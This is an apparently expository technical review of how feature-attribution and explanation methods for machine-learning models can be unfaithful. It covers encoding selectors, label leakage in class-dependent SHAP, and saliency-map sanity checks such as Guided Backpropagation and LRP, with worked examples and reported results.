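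On the synthetic data, REAL-X selected $x_{11}$ every time. It also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its selector trains against a predictor built in the same way as the evaluator. A study avoided that problem by having two expert radiologists look at 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart, and rank the four methods by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists found its selections more useful, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

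Ellinson and colleagues note that the REAL-X predictor's task is hard because the number of possible masks grows exponentially with the number of features. Their method, Hide&Seek, returns to joint training but fills hidden features with values drawn at random from the data. The replacement for a hidden $x_{11}$ then looks like any other value of $x_{11}$, so the predictor cannot easily detect it. The method identified $x_{11}$ in a median of 100% of cases and ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

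The proof that Hide&Seek prevents leakage assumes all-or-nothing masks and replacement values that fit the selected features. The working version blends real and random values and draws each feature separately, so the proof does not cover it, and the evidence that it prevents leakage is experimental. Hide&Seek also does not always select features better than INVASE does. On one task with strongly correlated credit-card data, it found 67% of the important features, while INVASE found all of them.

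### Labels in the data or a fixed model

None of these experiments shows a post-hoc method misdescribing a pre-existing model. Jethani and colleagues allow the $y$ in the joint objective to be either a label in the data or the output of a trained model, but in their experiments the networks learned to predict the dataset labels. L2X's single pixels therefore hide how L2X itself classified the digits.

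Like the two versions of SHAP, a selector can be used to explain either the data or the model. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, observe that the literature often blends these two aims. They say that a selector meant to explain a fixed model should predict labels drawn from that model's outputs. If those outputs met the lemmas' conditions, the lemmas would still apply and the objective would still reward a code. The experiments show that joint training can produce an inverted explainer, but they do not measure how often one has been used to explain an existing model.

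### A formal definition and a test

Puli and colleagues define encoding as information about the label that the choice of features carries beyond the values of those features. In one of their examples, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are fair coin flips. When $x_3 = 1$ the label copies $x_1$ with probability 0.9, and when $x_3 = 0$ it copies $x_2$ with probability 0.9. The explainer shows $x_1$ when $x_3 = 1$ and $x_2$ when $x_3 = 0$, but never shows $x_3$ itself.

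Suppose the explainer shows $x_1 = 1$. Someone who knew only that value would give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 when $x_3 = 1$ and 0.5 when $x_3 = 0$. Someone who also knew that the explainer had selected $x_1$ could infer that $x_3 = 1$ and would raise the probability to 0.9, so the selection adds information that is not in the value.

In general, let $E_v$ be 1 when the explainer selects the set of features $v$, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for selections and values that occur with positive probability,

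$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

In words, the label depends on whether the explainer selected $v$, even after we know the values of the features in $v$. This condition covers both the one-pixel code for digits and the omission of $x_{11}$, so it is broader than passing on the prediction. Class-dependent methods, whose scores change with the class being explained, can leak a label in a related way.

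The test, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score, which is the average log-probability of the label given the selected values. It then subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)\bigr]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the selected values. It is zero for every non-encoding explanation. Puli and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 in their experiments. The scores for the coin flips can be worked out by hand.

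| What the explainer shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ and the coin the label copies | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin the label copies (encoding) | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $x_1$ | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $x_3$ | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the complete explanation. But if the explainer may show only one feature, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation above either constant one. ROAR does worse in the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, which removes the selected features and checks whether the rest still predict the label. Once the copied coin is removed, the remaining two features give no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. In practice, trained models estimate both of its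 terms, and their errors can change the ranking.

By this definition, REAL-X can encode as well. Puli and colleagues used images divided into four patches, in which the colour of one side determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal picture. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. Its predictor had not learned a code, but its selector had still used the colour to choose the patch. Random-mask training stops the predictor from reading a code, but a tight limit on features can still produce a selection that leaves out a feature it depends on.

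An explainer can also pass the test and still be inverted. The inverted loan explainer always shows credit history, and a selection that never changes cannot encode anything, so STRIPE-X would find no encoding.

### Text models that select words and then predict

The same failure appeared in research on text before 2021. Many text models first select some of the input words, called a rationale, and then predict from those words alone. Yu and colleagues (2019) call the failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They describe a model that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, so the position of the selected word reveals the label regardless of what the word is.

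They also tried a selector that predicts the label from the full text and then selects words to support it. They warned that this would make degeneration worse, because the selector could select full stops from positive texts and commas from negative ones. To prevent this, they added a third network that is trained to predict the label from the words left out. If the selector relies on a code, the informative words are among those left out, so the third network can predict the label and training penalizes the selector.

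Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such signals in existing models. They trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. For one model of film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As they point out, this does not prove that the model's own predictor used the positions, because the words that indicate a reviewer's opinion may appear in different places in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

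They also describe a selector that needs no code. In their invented review, the writer praises a film about the history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A selector could classify the review from the word "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", a word likely to lead the predictor to the same classification. The substitution is hard to notice because "disappointed" does support the prediction.

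Degeneration still occurs in newer work. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), the network eventually selected the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other, so the researchers discarded versions in which the selected positions differed too much between classes. Yet *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the standard design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

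Asking a language model to select the words does not necessarily help. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews containing one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. They told the model to select every word it had relied on, but on more than 70% of the reviews it selected the adjective that applied to the film and not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation would reach.

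Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) give the text example closest to inversion in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They built explanations for film reviews using the predicted labels but no other information from the prediction model, so any model that gave the same labels would have received the same explanations. EVAL-X measures how well the selected words predict the label. With only ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, the explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, enough to escape detection as encoding. Words chosen to fit a label can score well on this measure regardless of what the model used.

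## Attributions computed for one class

Hsia and colleagues deliberately built explanations from the predicted label. Ordinary attribution methods also take a class as input, because a classifier returns one probability per class and the method needs a single number to explain. Users of SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that raise a convolutional network's score for a class, therefore choose a class, usually the predicted one. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call such methods class-dependent because their scores change with the class, and argue that the explanations can make the chosen class look more likely than it is.

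Showing only the top features can hide evidence against the named class. A feature that lowers the probability of that class gets a negative score, so it ranks below features that have no effect. A display of the top 10% of features by signed score therefore leaves out the strongest evidence against the class first.

### A word missing from a discharge summary

The paper's example is a patient whose discharge summary gives a 55% chance of readmission. The summary includes "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" means patient). An explanation that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

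Jethani and colleagues give only the two percentages, but a calculation with odds shows how one word could make this difference. Suppose that the odds of readmission are even before anyone reads the summary, that "chest pain" multiplies them by 4, and that "denies" multiplies them by 0.3. These multipliers are illustrative values chosen to fit the percentages. With both pieces of text, the odds are

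$$1 \times 4 \times 0.3 = 1.2, \qquad \frac{1.2}{1 + 1.2} \approx 55\%$$

Without "denies" the odds are 4, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

SHAP handles this case correctly. If it explains the log-odds, "chest pain" scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and "denies" scores $\ln 0.3 \approx -1.20$, so "denies" matters almost as much as "chest pain". The scores mislead only when somebody turns them into a list of the text that most favours readmission.

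Such a list can also change abruptly when the predicted class changes. If "denies" multiplied the odds by 0.2 instead, the chance of readmission would fall by about 10 percentage points to 44%, and the model would predict no readmission. SHAP would then explain that class, so both signs would flip and "denies", a reason against readmission, would replace the reason for readmission at the top of the list.

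The list is not inverted under the working definition, because a model that reached 55% using other words would get different SHAP scores. It still resembles a rationalisation, since it explains whichever class the model predicted.

### True labels and predicted labels

Someone with labelled test data can ask for an explanation of the true class instead of the predicted one. According to the paper's Lemma 1, a class-dependent method given the true label can select features that predict the label better, on average, than the whole input does. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage, and it is closely related to encoding.

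Their proof uses two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second always equals ½. The label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + ½)/2$, which is 0.35 when $x_1 = 0.2$. If the label is 1, the explainer shows only the constant, and a reader who knows nothing else gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. If the label is 0, the explainer shows $x_1$, and the reader correctly gives label 0 a probability of 0.65. The true label never looks less likely than it should, and sometimes looks more likely, because the explainer uses the label to choose which feature to show.

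By Lemma 2, a class-independent method, which uses only the input, cannot do this on average. The lemma also covers methods that explain the predicted class, because the model computes its prediction from the input, so the explainer has no outside information about the answer.

According to Lemma 3, a method that explains the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is for some inputs. The proof uses three classes and a model that always predicts class 1. The feature $x_1$ equals 1 in 80% of cases, and $x_2$ equals 1 in 50% of cases. The explainer shows $x_1$ when it equals 1 and shows $x_2$ otherwise.

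| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Feature shown | Probability of class 1 given both features | Probability given the shown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x_1 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | $x_2 = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The explanation overstates class 1 for two inputs and understates it for one. Lemmas 1 and 3 show only that such methods exist, and their proofs use invented explainers rather than SHAP or LIME. The readmission calculation suggests that a top-features list from SHAP can have the same effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

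Jethani and colleagues also describe a clinician who starts a shift with no time to read all of a patient's notes. A model estimates that the patient has a 52% risk of death and highlights the passages that support this prediction. The clinician may miss passages that point towards survival and would affect the patient's care.

### Explaining all the class probabilities at once

The proposed alternative is a distribution-aware method, which scores features by their effect on all the class probabilities together. It prefers features that, shown alone, lead to nearly the same probabilities as the whole input. The paper measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree:

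$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The best ranking $e^*$ is the one with the smallest average divergence over inputs and over every percentage $n$ of features that a display might show:

$$e^* = \arg\min_e \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(F(y \mid x) \,\|\, F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x))})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$F(y \mid x)$ stands for the class probabilities given the whole input, and the second term uses only the top $n$% of features. Finding this ranking directly is hard because the choice of top features changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient-based training does not work. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose SHAP-KL, which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value of a set of features $S$. In ordinary SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's output for the named class. In SHAP-KL it is

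$$v(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_S)\bigr)$$

A feature gets a positive score if adding it tends to bring the probabilities closer to the full prediction. Each feature has one score instead of one per class. SHAP-KL estimates the probabilities with a surrogate trained on randomly masked inputs, like the evaluator in EVAL-X. FastSHAP-KL trains another network to produce the scores in a single pass. For 2,500 retinal images, SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes, whereas FastSHAP-KL took about half a minute after 2,918 minutes of training.

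A third phrase in the discharge summary shows how far SHAP-KL can be from the best ranking. Suppose "lives alone" multiplies the odds of readmission by 1.5, so the full text gives odds of 1.8, or a probability of 64%. The display has room for two of the three phrases.

| Text shown | Apparent chance of readmission | KL divergence from the full prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "chest pain" and "denies" | 55% | 0.019 |
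| "chest pain" and "lives alone" | 86% | 0.142 |
| "denies" and "lives alone" | 31% | 0.233 |

SHAP ranks "denies" last and so shows the pair that suggests 86%. The ranking that minimises the average divergence puts "denies" second and so shows the pair that suggests 55%. SHAP-KL gives "chest pain" 0.107, "lives alone" 0.032 and "denies" −0.097, so it shows the same misleading pair as SHAP. The score for "denies" is negative because the Shapley formula averages over all subsets, including those without "chest pain", where adding "denies" moves the prediction further from 64%. Jethani and colleagues expect a distribution-aware method to highlight a suitable mix of evidence for and against a class. In this example, the ranking that minimises the average divergence does so, but SHAP-KL does not.

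SHAP-KL also doesn't show which class a feature favours. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) object in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* that it reduces the prediction to a single number, which hides which part of the distribution a feature affected. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) avoid this by giving each feature a contribution to the whole set of class probabilities. They prove that their version is the only one that meets the usual Shapley conditions on the space of class probabilities.

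*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison of whole distributions to language models. Its method removes one sentence at a time from the text supplied with a question. It then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, summed over the answer. On one question-answering dataset, the method identified the relevant sentence about 10.7% more accurately than the alternatives, averaged over four models. The test counted a sentence as right if it matched the dataset's reference sentence, which may not be the one the model used.

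### Ten methods on three clinical datasets

To compare methods, Jethani and colleagues plot inclusion curves. They give a surrogate only the top $n$% of features and record the average log-probability it assigns to the true label as $n$ increases from 0 to 100. The area under the curve (iAUC) summarises the results. It is negative for these data, and values closer to zero are better.

The tests used heart traces with or without a conduction fault, retinal photographs showing five grades of diabetic eye disease, and discharge summaries labelled by readmission within 30 days. Given the true label, many of the seven class-dependent methods scored higher with a subset of the features than the surrogate did with the full input, on all three datasets. Lemma 1 allows this pattern, but an imperfect surrogate could also produce it. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL give a rough idea of the surrogate's error,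 because by Lemma 2 they cannot beat the full input on average if the surrogate is perfect. They beat it only slightly, on one dataset each, and by less than the class-dependent methods did. Leakage is therefore a likelier explanation than surrogate error for most of the class-dependent methods' excess.

The results are much less clear when the class-dependent methods explain the predicted class, which is how people usually use them.

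| Method | Heart traces | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution-aware** | | | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| **Class-dependent** | | | |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
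| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

SmoothGrad averages the output's gradients over noisy copies of the input. SHAP-S is the best comparison for SHAP-KL, because both use the same kind of surrogate and differ only in what they explain. SHAP-KL did clearly better than SHAP-S on the heart traces, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other two datasets. In an additional test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

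The best scores in the table don't settle the question either. REAL-X narrowly beat Grad-CAM on the heart traces, but their intervals almost coincide. FastSHAP-KL led on the retinal images by more than the uncertainty, but REAL-X did worse there than every class-dependent method except Grad-CAM. On the discharge summaries, the class-dependent methods did slightly better on average, but all the scores lie between −0.635 and −0.614, not far above the −0.693 that a constant guess of 50% would get.

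The retinal scores also depend on the surrogate. The test set had equal numbers of all five grades, so a constant guess of 20% for each would score −1.609, which is better than four of the ten methods and also better than SHAP-S. The surrogate was trained on data in which 73.5% of eyes were normal, so it probably gave the rarer grades too little probability when few features were visible. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports that, across four datasets, the effect of perturbing features varied substantially between classes, which a single average can hide.

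Jethani and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed. They recommend distribution-aware methods when the explainer has access to the true label, but say it is unclear which type of method is preferable when the explanation is for the predicted class.

### Explanations of why the model chose one class

SHAP can show the evidence against a class if the display includes negative scores. In the readmission example, a chart with bars of 1.39 and −1.20 shows that the evidence nearly balances. Ranking features by the absolute size of their scores would also keep "denies" near the top. Neither remedy works for standard Grad-CAM, because it sets negative values to zero before anyone sees the map.

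Full signed scores may still not lead to better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants saw bar charts from eight versions of SHAP, or no explanation. None of the versions made the participants' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the participants more confident. The study did not include SHAP-KL, so its results don't show whether distribution-aware scores would have helped.

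Explaining one class is also a legitimate goal. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. The chemist asks about the same class for every molecule and wants the features that raise that class's probability, so SHAP-KL's neutrality between classes would be a drawback.

Some researchers want explanations to depend more on the class. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) replaces "why P?" with "why P rather than Q?" and attributes the difference between the model's scores for the two classes. SHAP needs no new method for this because, as *Shapley in Context* (2026) points out, the attribution for the difference between two classes' scores equals the difference between their attributions. Evidence that supports both classes equally therefore cancels out.

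In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether image explanations distinguish between a network's two most likely classes. They compared the top 5% of pixels for each class and checked whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM failed this test on three of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A method whose definition depends on the class can therefore still reveal little about why one class beat another. Their own contrastive method passed on all four networks, but the pixels it chose were not always the most influential. On one network, removing them lowered the model's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for the pixels chosen by LayerCAM, a rival method.

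The two aims can lead researchers to opposite verdicts on the same result. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated tests of a method that subtracts evidence for competing classes, using bird photographs on which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. On average, this runner-up had 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46.1% when they blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring it, and to 75.9% when they used the contrastive version of Grad-CAM instead.

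Eriksson and colleagues count the larger rise as a success because the method found the regions that favour that species over its rival. By the standard of Jethani and colleagues, the selected regions greatly overstate the species' probability. Both descriptions are accurate. A user who wants to tell two birds apart may prefer the contrastive map, but it does not show how sure the model was.

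## Saliency maps computed by a backward pass

Many attribution methods for images, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, start from the score for a class and work back through the network. The direction of a calculation does not determine what its result depends on, so these methods do not necessarily produce inverted explanations. The two are easy to confuse because an inverted explanation also starts from the output.

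For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at the input (1, 3), the forward pass computes $a = x_1^2 = 1$ and then $f = a x_2 = 3$. The backward pass starts at $f$ and multiplies the slopes of these steps. The slope of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $x_2 = 3$, and the slope of $a$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1 = 2$, so the slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is 6. Running forward again with $x_1$ raised to 1.01 estimates the same slope, since $f$ rises to 3.0603, an increase of about 6 times the change in $x_1$. Programmers prefer the backward pass because it finds the slopes for all the pixels at once, whereas changing one pixel at a time takes a separate run for each.

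The slopes also depend on how the function reached its output. The function $x_1 x_2$ also returns 3 at (1, 3), but its slope for $x_1$ is 3 instead of 6, so the backward pass distinguishes the two functions.

### Guided Backpropagation

A saliency map displays an attribution as a picture, with one score per pixel. The simplest kind, the gradient map, shows the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel and usually looks like noise. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation, which produces much cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass.

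The alteration concerns the ReLU, a step in most image networks that keeps a positive number $y$ and replaces a negative one with 0. Let $R$ be the slope that arrives at a ReLU from the output side. An ordinary backward pass lets $R$ through if $y$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires $R$ itself to be positive:

$$T = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } y > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

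Once the rule discards the negative slopes, the result is no longer the slope of the output, so a forward check like the one above can fail.

A small made-up network shows how badly it can fail. The input is a patch of two pixels, and the network has two copies of each of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels and applies a ReLU. The class score is the sum of the outputs from one set of copies minus the sum from the other. The two sums are always equal, so the score is 0 for every patch, and a correct map would be blank.

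For the patch (1, 0), only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) give positive sums. The ordinary backward pass adds these two filters and then subtracts their copies, which leaves (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation drops the subtracted copies and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). For the patch (0, 1), it returns (0, 2). In both cases the map is twice the patch, even though the model ignores its input.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved a general version of this. In a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is explaining. A filter is active on an image patch only if its weights match the patch to some extent, so the average of many active filters looks like the patch. The gradient map adds some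 of these filters and subtracts others, so the average is noise.

The effect requires small filters, because a few filters are enough to reproduce a small patch. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave better pictures than a network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The early filters respond to edges and other patterns, so smooth patches disappear and the map resembles a drawing of the object. The later layers, which turn these patterns into a decision, have little effect on the map. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used image network, but gave the layers above them random weights, the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

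They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

### Destroying a network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of observation into a general test. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. If a method depends on what the network learned, its maps should change. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels until it matched them on more than 95% of the training images, while its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

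| Method | After random weights | After shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered regions |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Outline remains, but signed ranking is unrelated to the original | Signs change, but outline remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change reported | Changes, but most of the digit still scores positive |

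Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed the test with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps, and a viewer who already knows the predicted class can easily read the edges as evidence for it.

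A bug in the 2018 code exaggerated the result for Guided Backpropagation by keeping the maps identical even when the early layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own runs, randomising the last layer still left the maps identical. The corrected finding fits Nie and colleagues' account, in which the early layers shape the map and the last ones barely matter.

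The mixed result for Integrated Gradients has a more innocent explanation. The method's formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel around a handwritten digit scores 0 whatever the network's weights, and the digit's outline remains visible in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. The zero scores are not an error, since a pixel that equals its baseline cannot have moved the output away from the baseline output, but a recognisable outline is no evidence that the network used the digit's shape.

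### Why later layers can lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in many other altered backward rules and explained it mathematically for a large group of them. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. A common version called LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation all count only positive contributions, so passing the scores down one layer means multiplying them by a matrix with no negative entries.

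Repeated multiplication by such matrices tends to wipe out differences. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with the whole score on the left unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with it on the right.

| Layers passed | "Cat" (left, right) | "Dog" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
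| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After a few more layers, the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix that sends every vector in the same direction. The network's last layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

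Their experiments agreed with the proof. On VGG-16, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Across 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical pictures. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

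DeepLIFT was the only altered backward rule they tested that avoided the convergence problem. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each affect the other during the backward pass. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative slopes at each ReLU, which makes its backward pass non-linear, so the matrix proof doesn't cover it. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not have the convergence problem because they either run the model on altered inputs or use its true gradient.

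### Maps that follow the input

Guided Backpropagation and LRP-α1β0 are unfaithful to the network's decision, but they are not inverted. In a direct test with the panda photograph, the output changed from "panda" to "busby" while the input stayed nearly the same, and the Guided Backpropagation map followed the input. An inverted explainer would have highlighted pixels that could justify "busby" instead.

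Like inverted explanations, these maps would look much the same if the later layers had reached the decision differently. They can also mislead readers in a similar way. A clear outline of an animal seems to support whichever animal the network predicts, so a viewer may rationalise the label using a map that has almost nothing to do with it.

The randomisation test cannot detect inversion, however, because it does not hold the output fixed. An explainer that ignored the network's workings and printed a stock drawing of the predicted species would pass, because randomising the weights usually changes the predicted species and therefore the drawing.

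### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images had distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so good maps of a trained network and a random one might both highlight it. Similar maps therefore do not necessarily mean the method is at fault.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. The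 gradient map did too, so these tasks gave no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

This is good evidence against the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but weaker evidence that the maps reflect the final decision. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely different ones, so the early layers differed too, and early layers that had learned to filter out baboons would be enough to produce the result. Their result does not affect the evidence from the panda experiment and the randomised last layer, which both concern the later stages of the network.

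In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that two kinds of test rank saliency methods differently. In one, they blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation does worse than both on randomisation tests.

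Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about 0, so their SSIM is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A method can therefore score well because its maps are noisy, as gradient maps are.

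Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers respond strongly to a face and weakly to the lake behind it, random upper layers will probably still give the face more influence. Their formula compares two equally large groups of units, one with activations ten times as strong as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution to the next unit is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed very little.

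A map that does well when regions are blurred doesn't necessarily explain a particular class, because an outline of the main object will often cover the pixels that matter. Binder and colleagues accept that blurring, too, produces partly implausible images. They don't dispute that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, not to rank methods that pass it.

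### Revised tests and current practice

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise in the maps on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex, instead of comparing maps. An expanded version, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), keeps the principle that explanations should respond to the model's parameters.

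Efficient MPRT might score Guided Backpropagation too favourably. Nie and colleagues found that the method's maps reproduce every fine detail of the image when the network is random, but only selected parts when it is trained. Efficient MPRT could therefore record a rise in complexity when the network is randomised, even though the later layers contribute almost nothing to either map.

The original test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it and its later variants as measures of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey report that Guided Backpropagation fails both of the 2018 tests and that Integrated Gradients passes both, but they give no result for LIME or SHAP. These results are based on the 2018 experiments, which were less favourable to Integrated Gradients than a simple pass suggests. Sarpong and Commey also warn that results depend on the implementation,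 architecture and dataset.

Researchers now tend to report several similarity measures, which can give very different results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced SplitLRP and tested it by randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The maps before and after had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which suggests almost no dependence on those layers, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in explanation map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what would be expected by chance. A smooth map with no negative values can keep a high cosine similarity even when its most important regions have moved.

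*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. It also reports a case much like the two-pixel network above. After full randomisation, a ResNet-50 image network's output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME and a version of SHAP switch on and off, and both methods correctly returned a uniform map.

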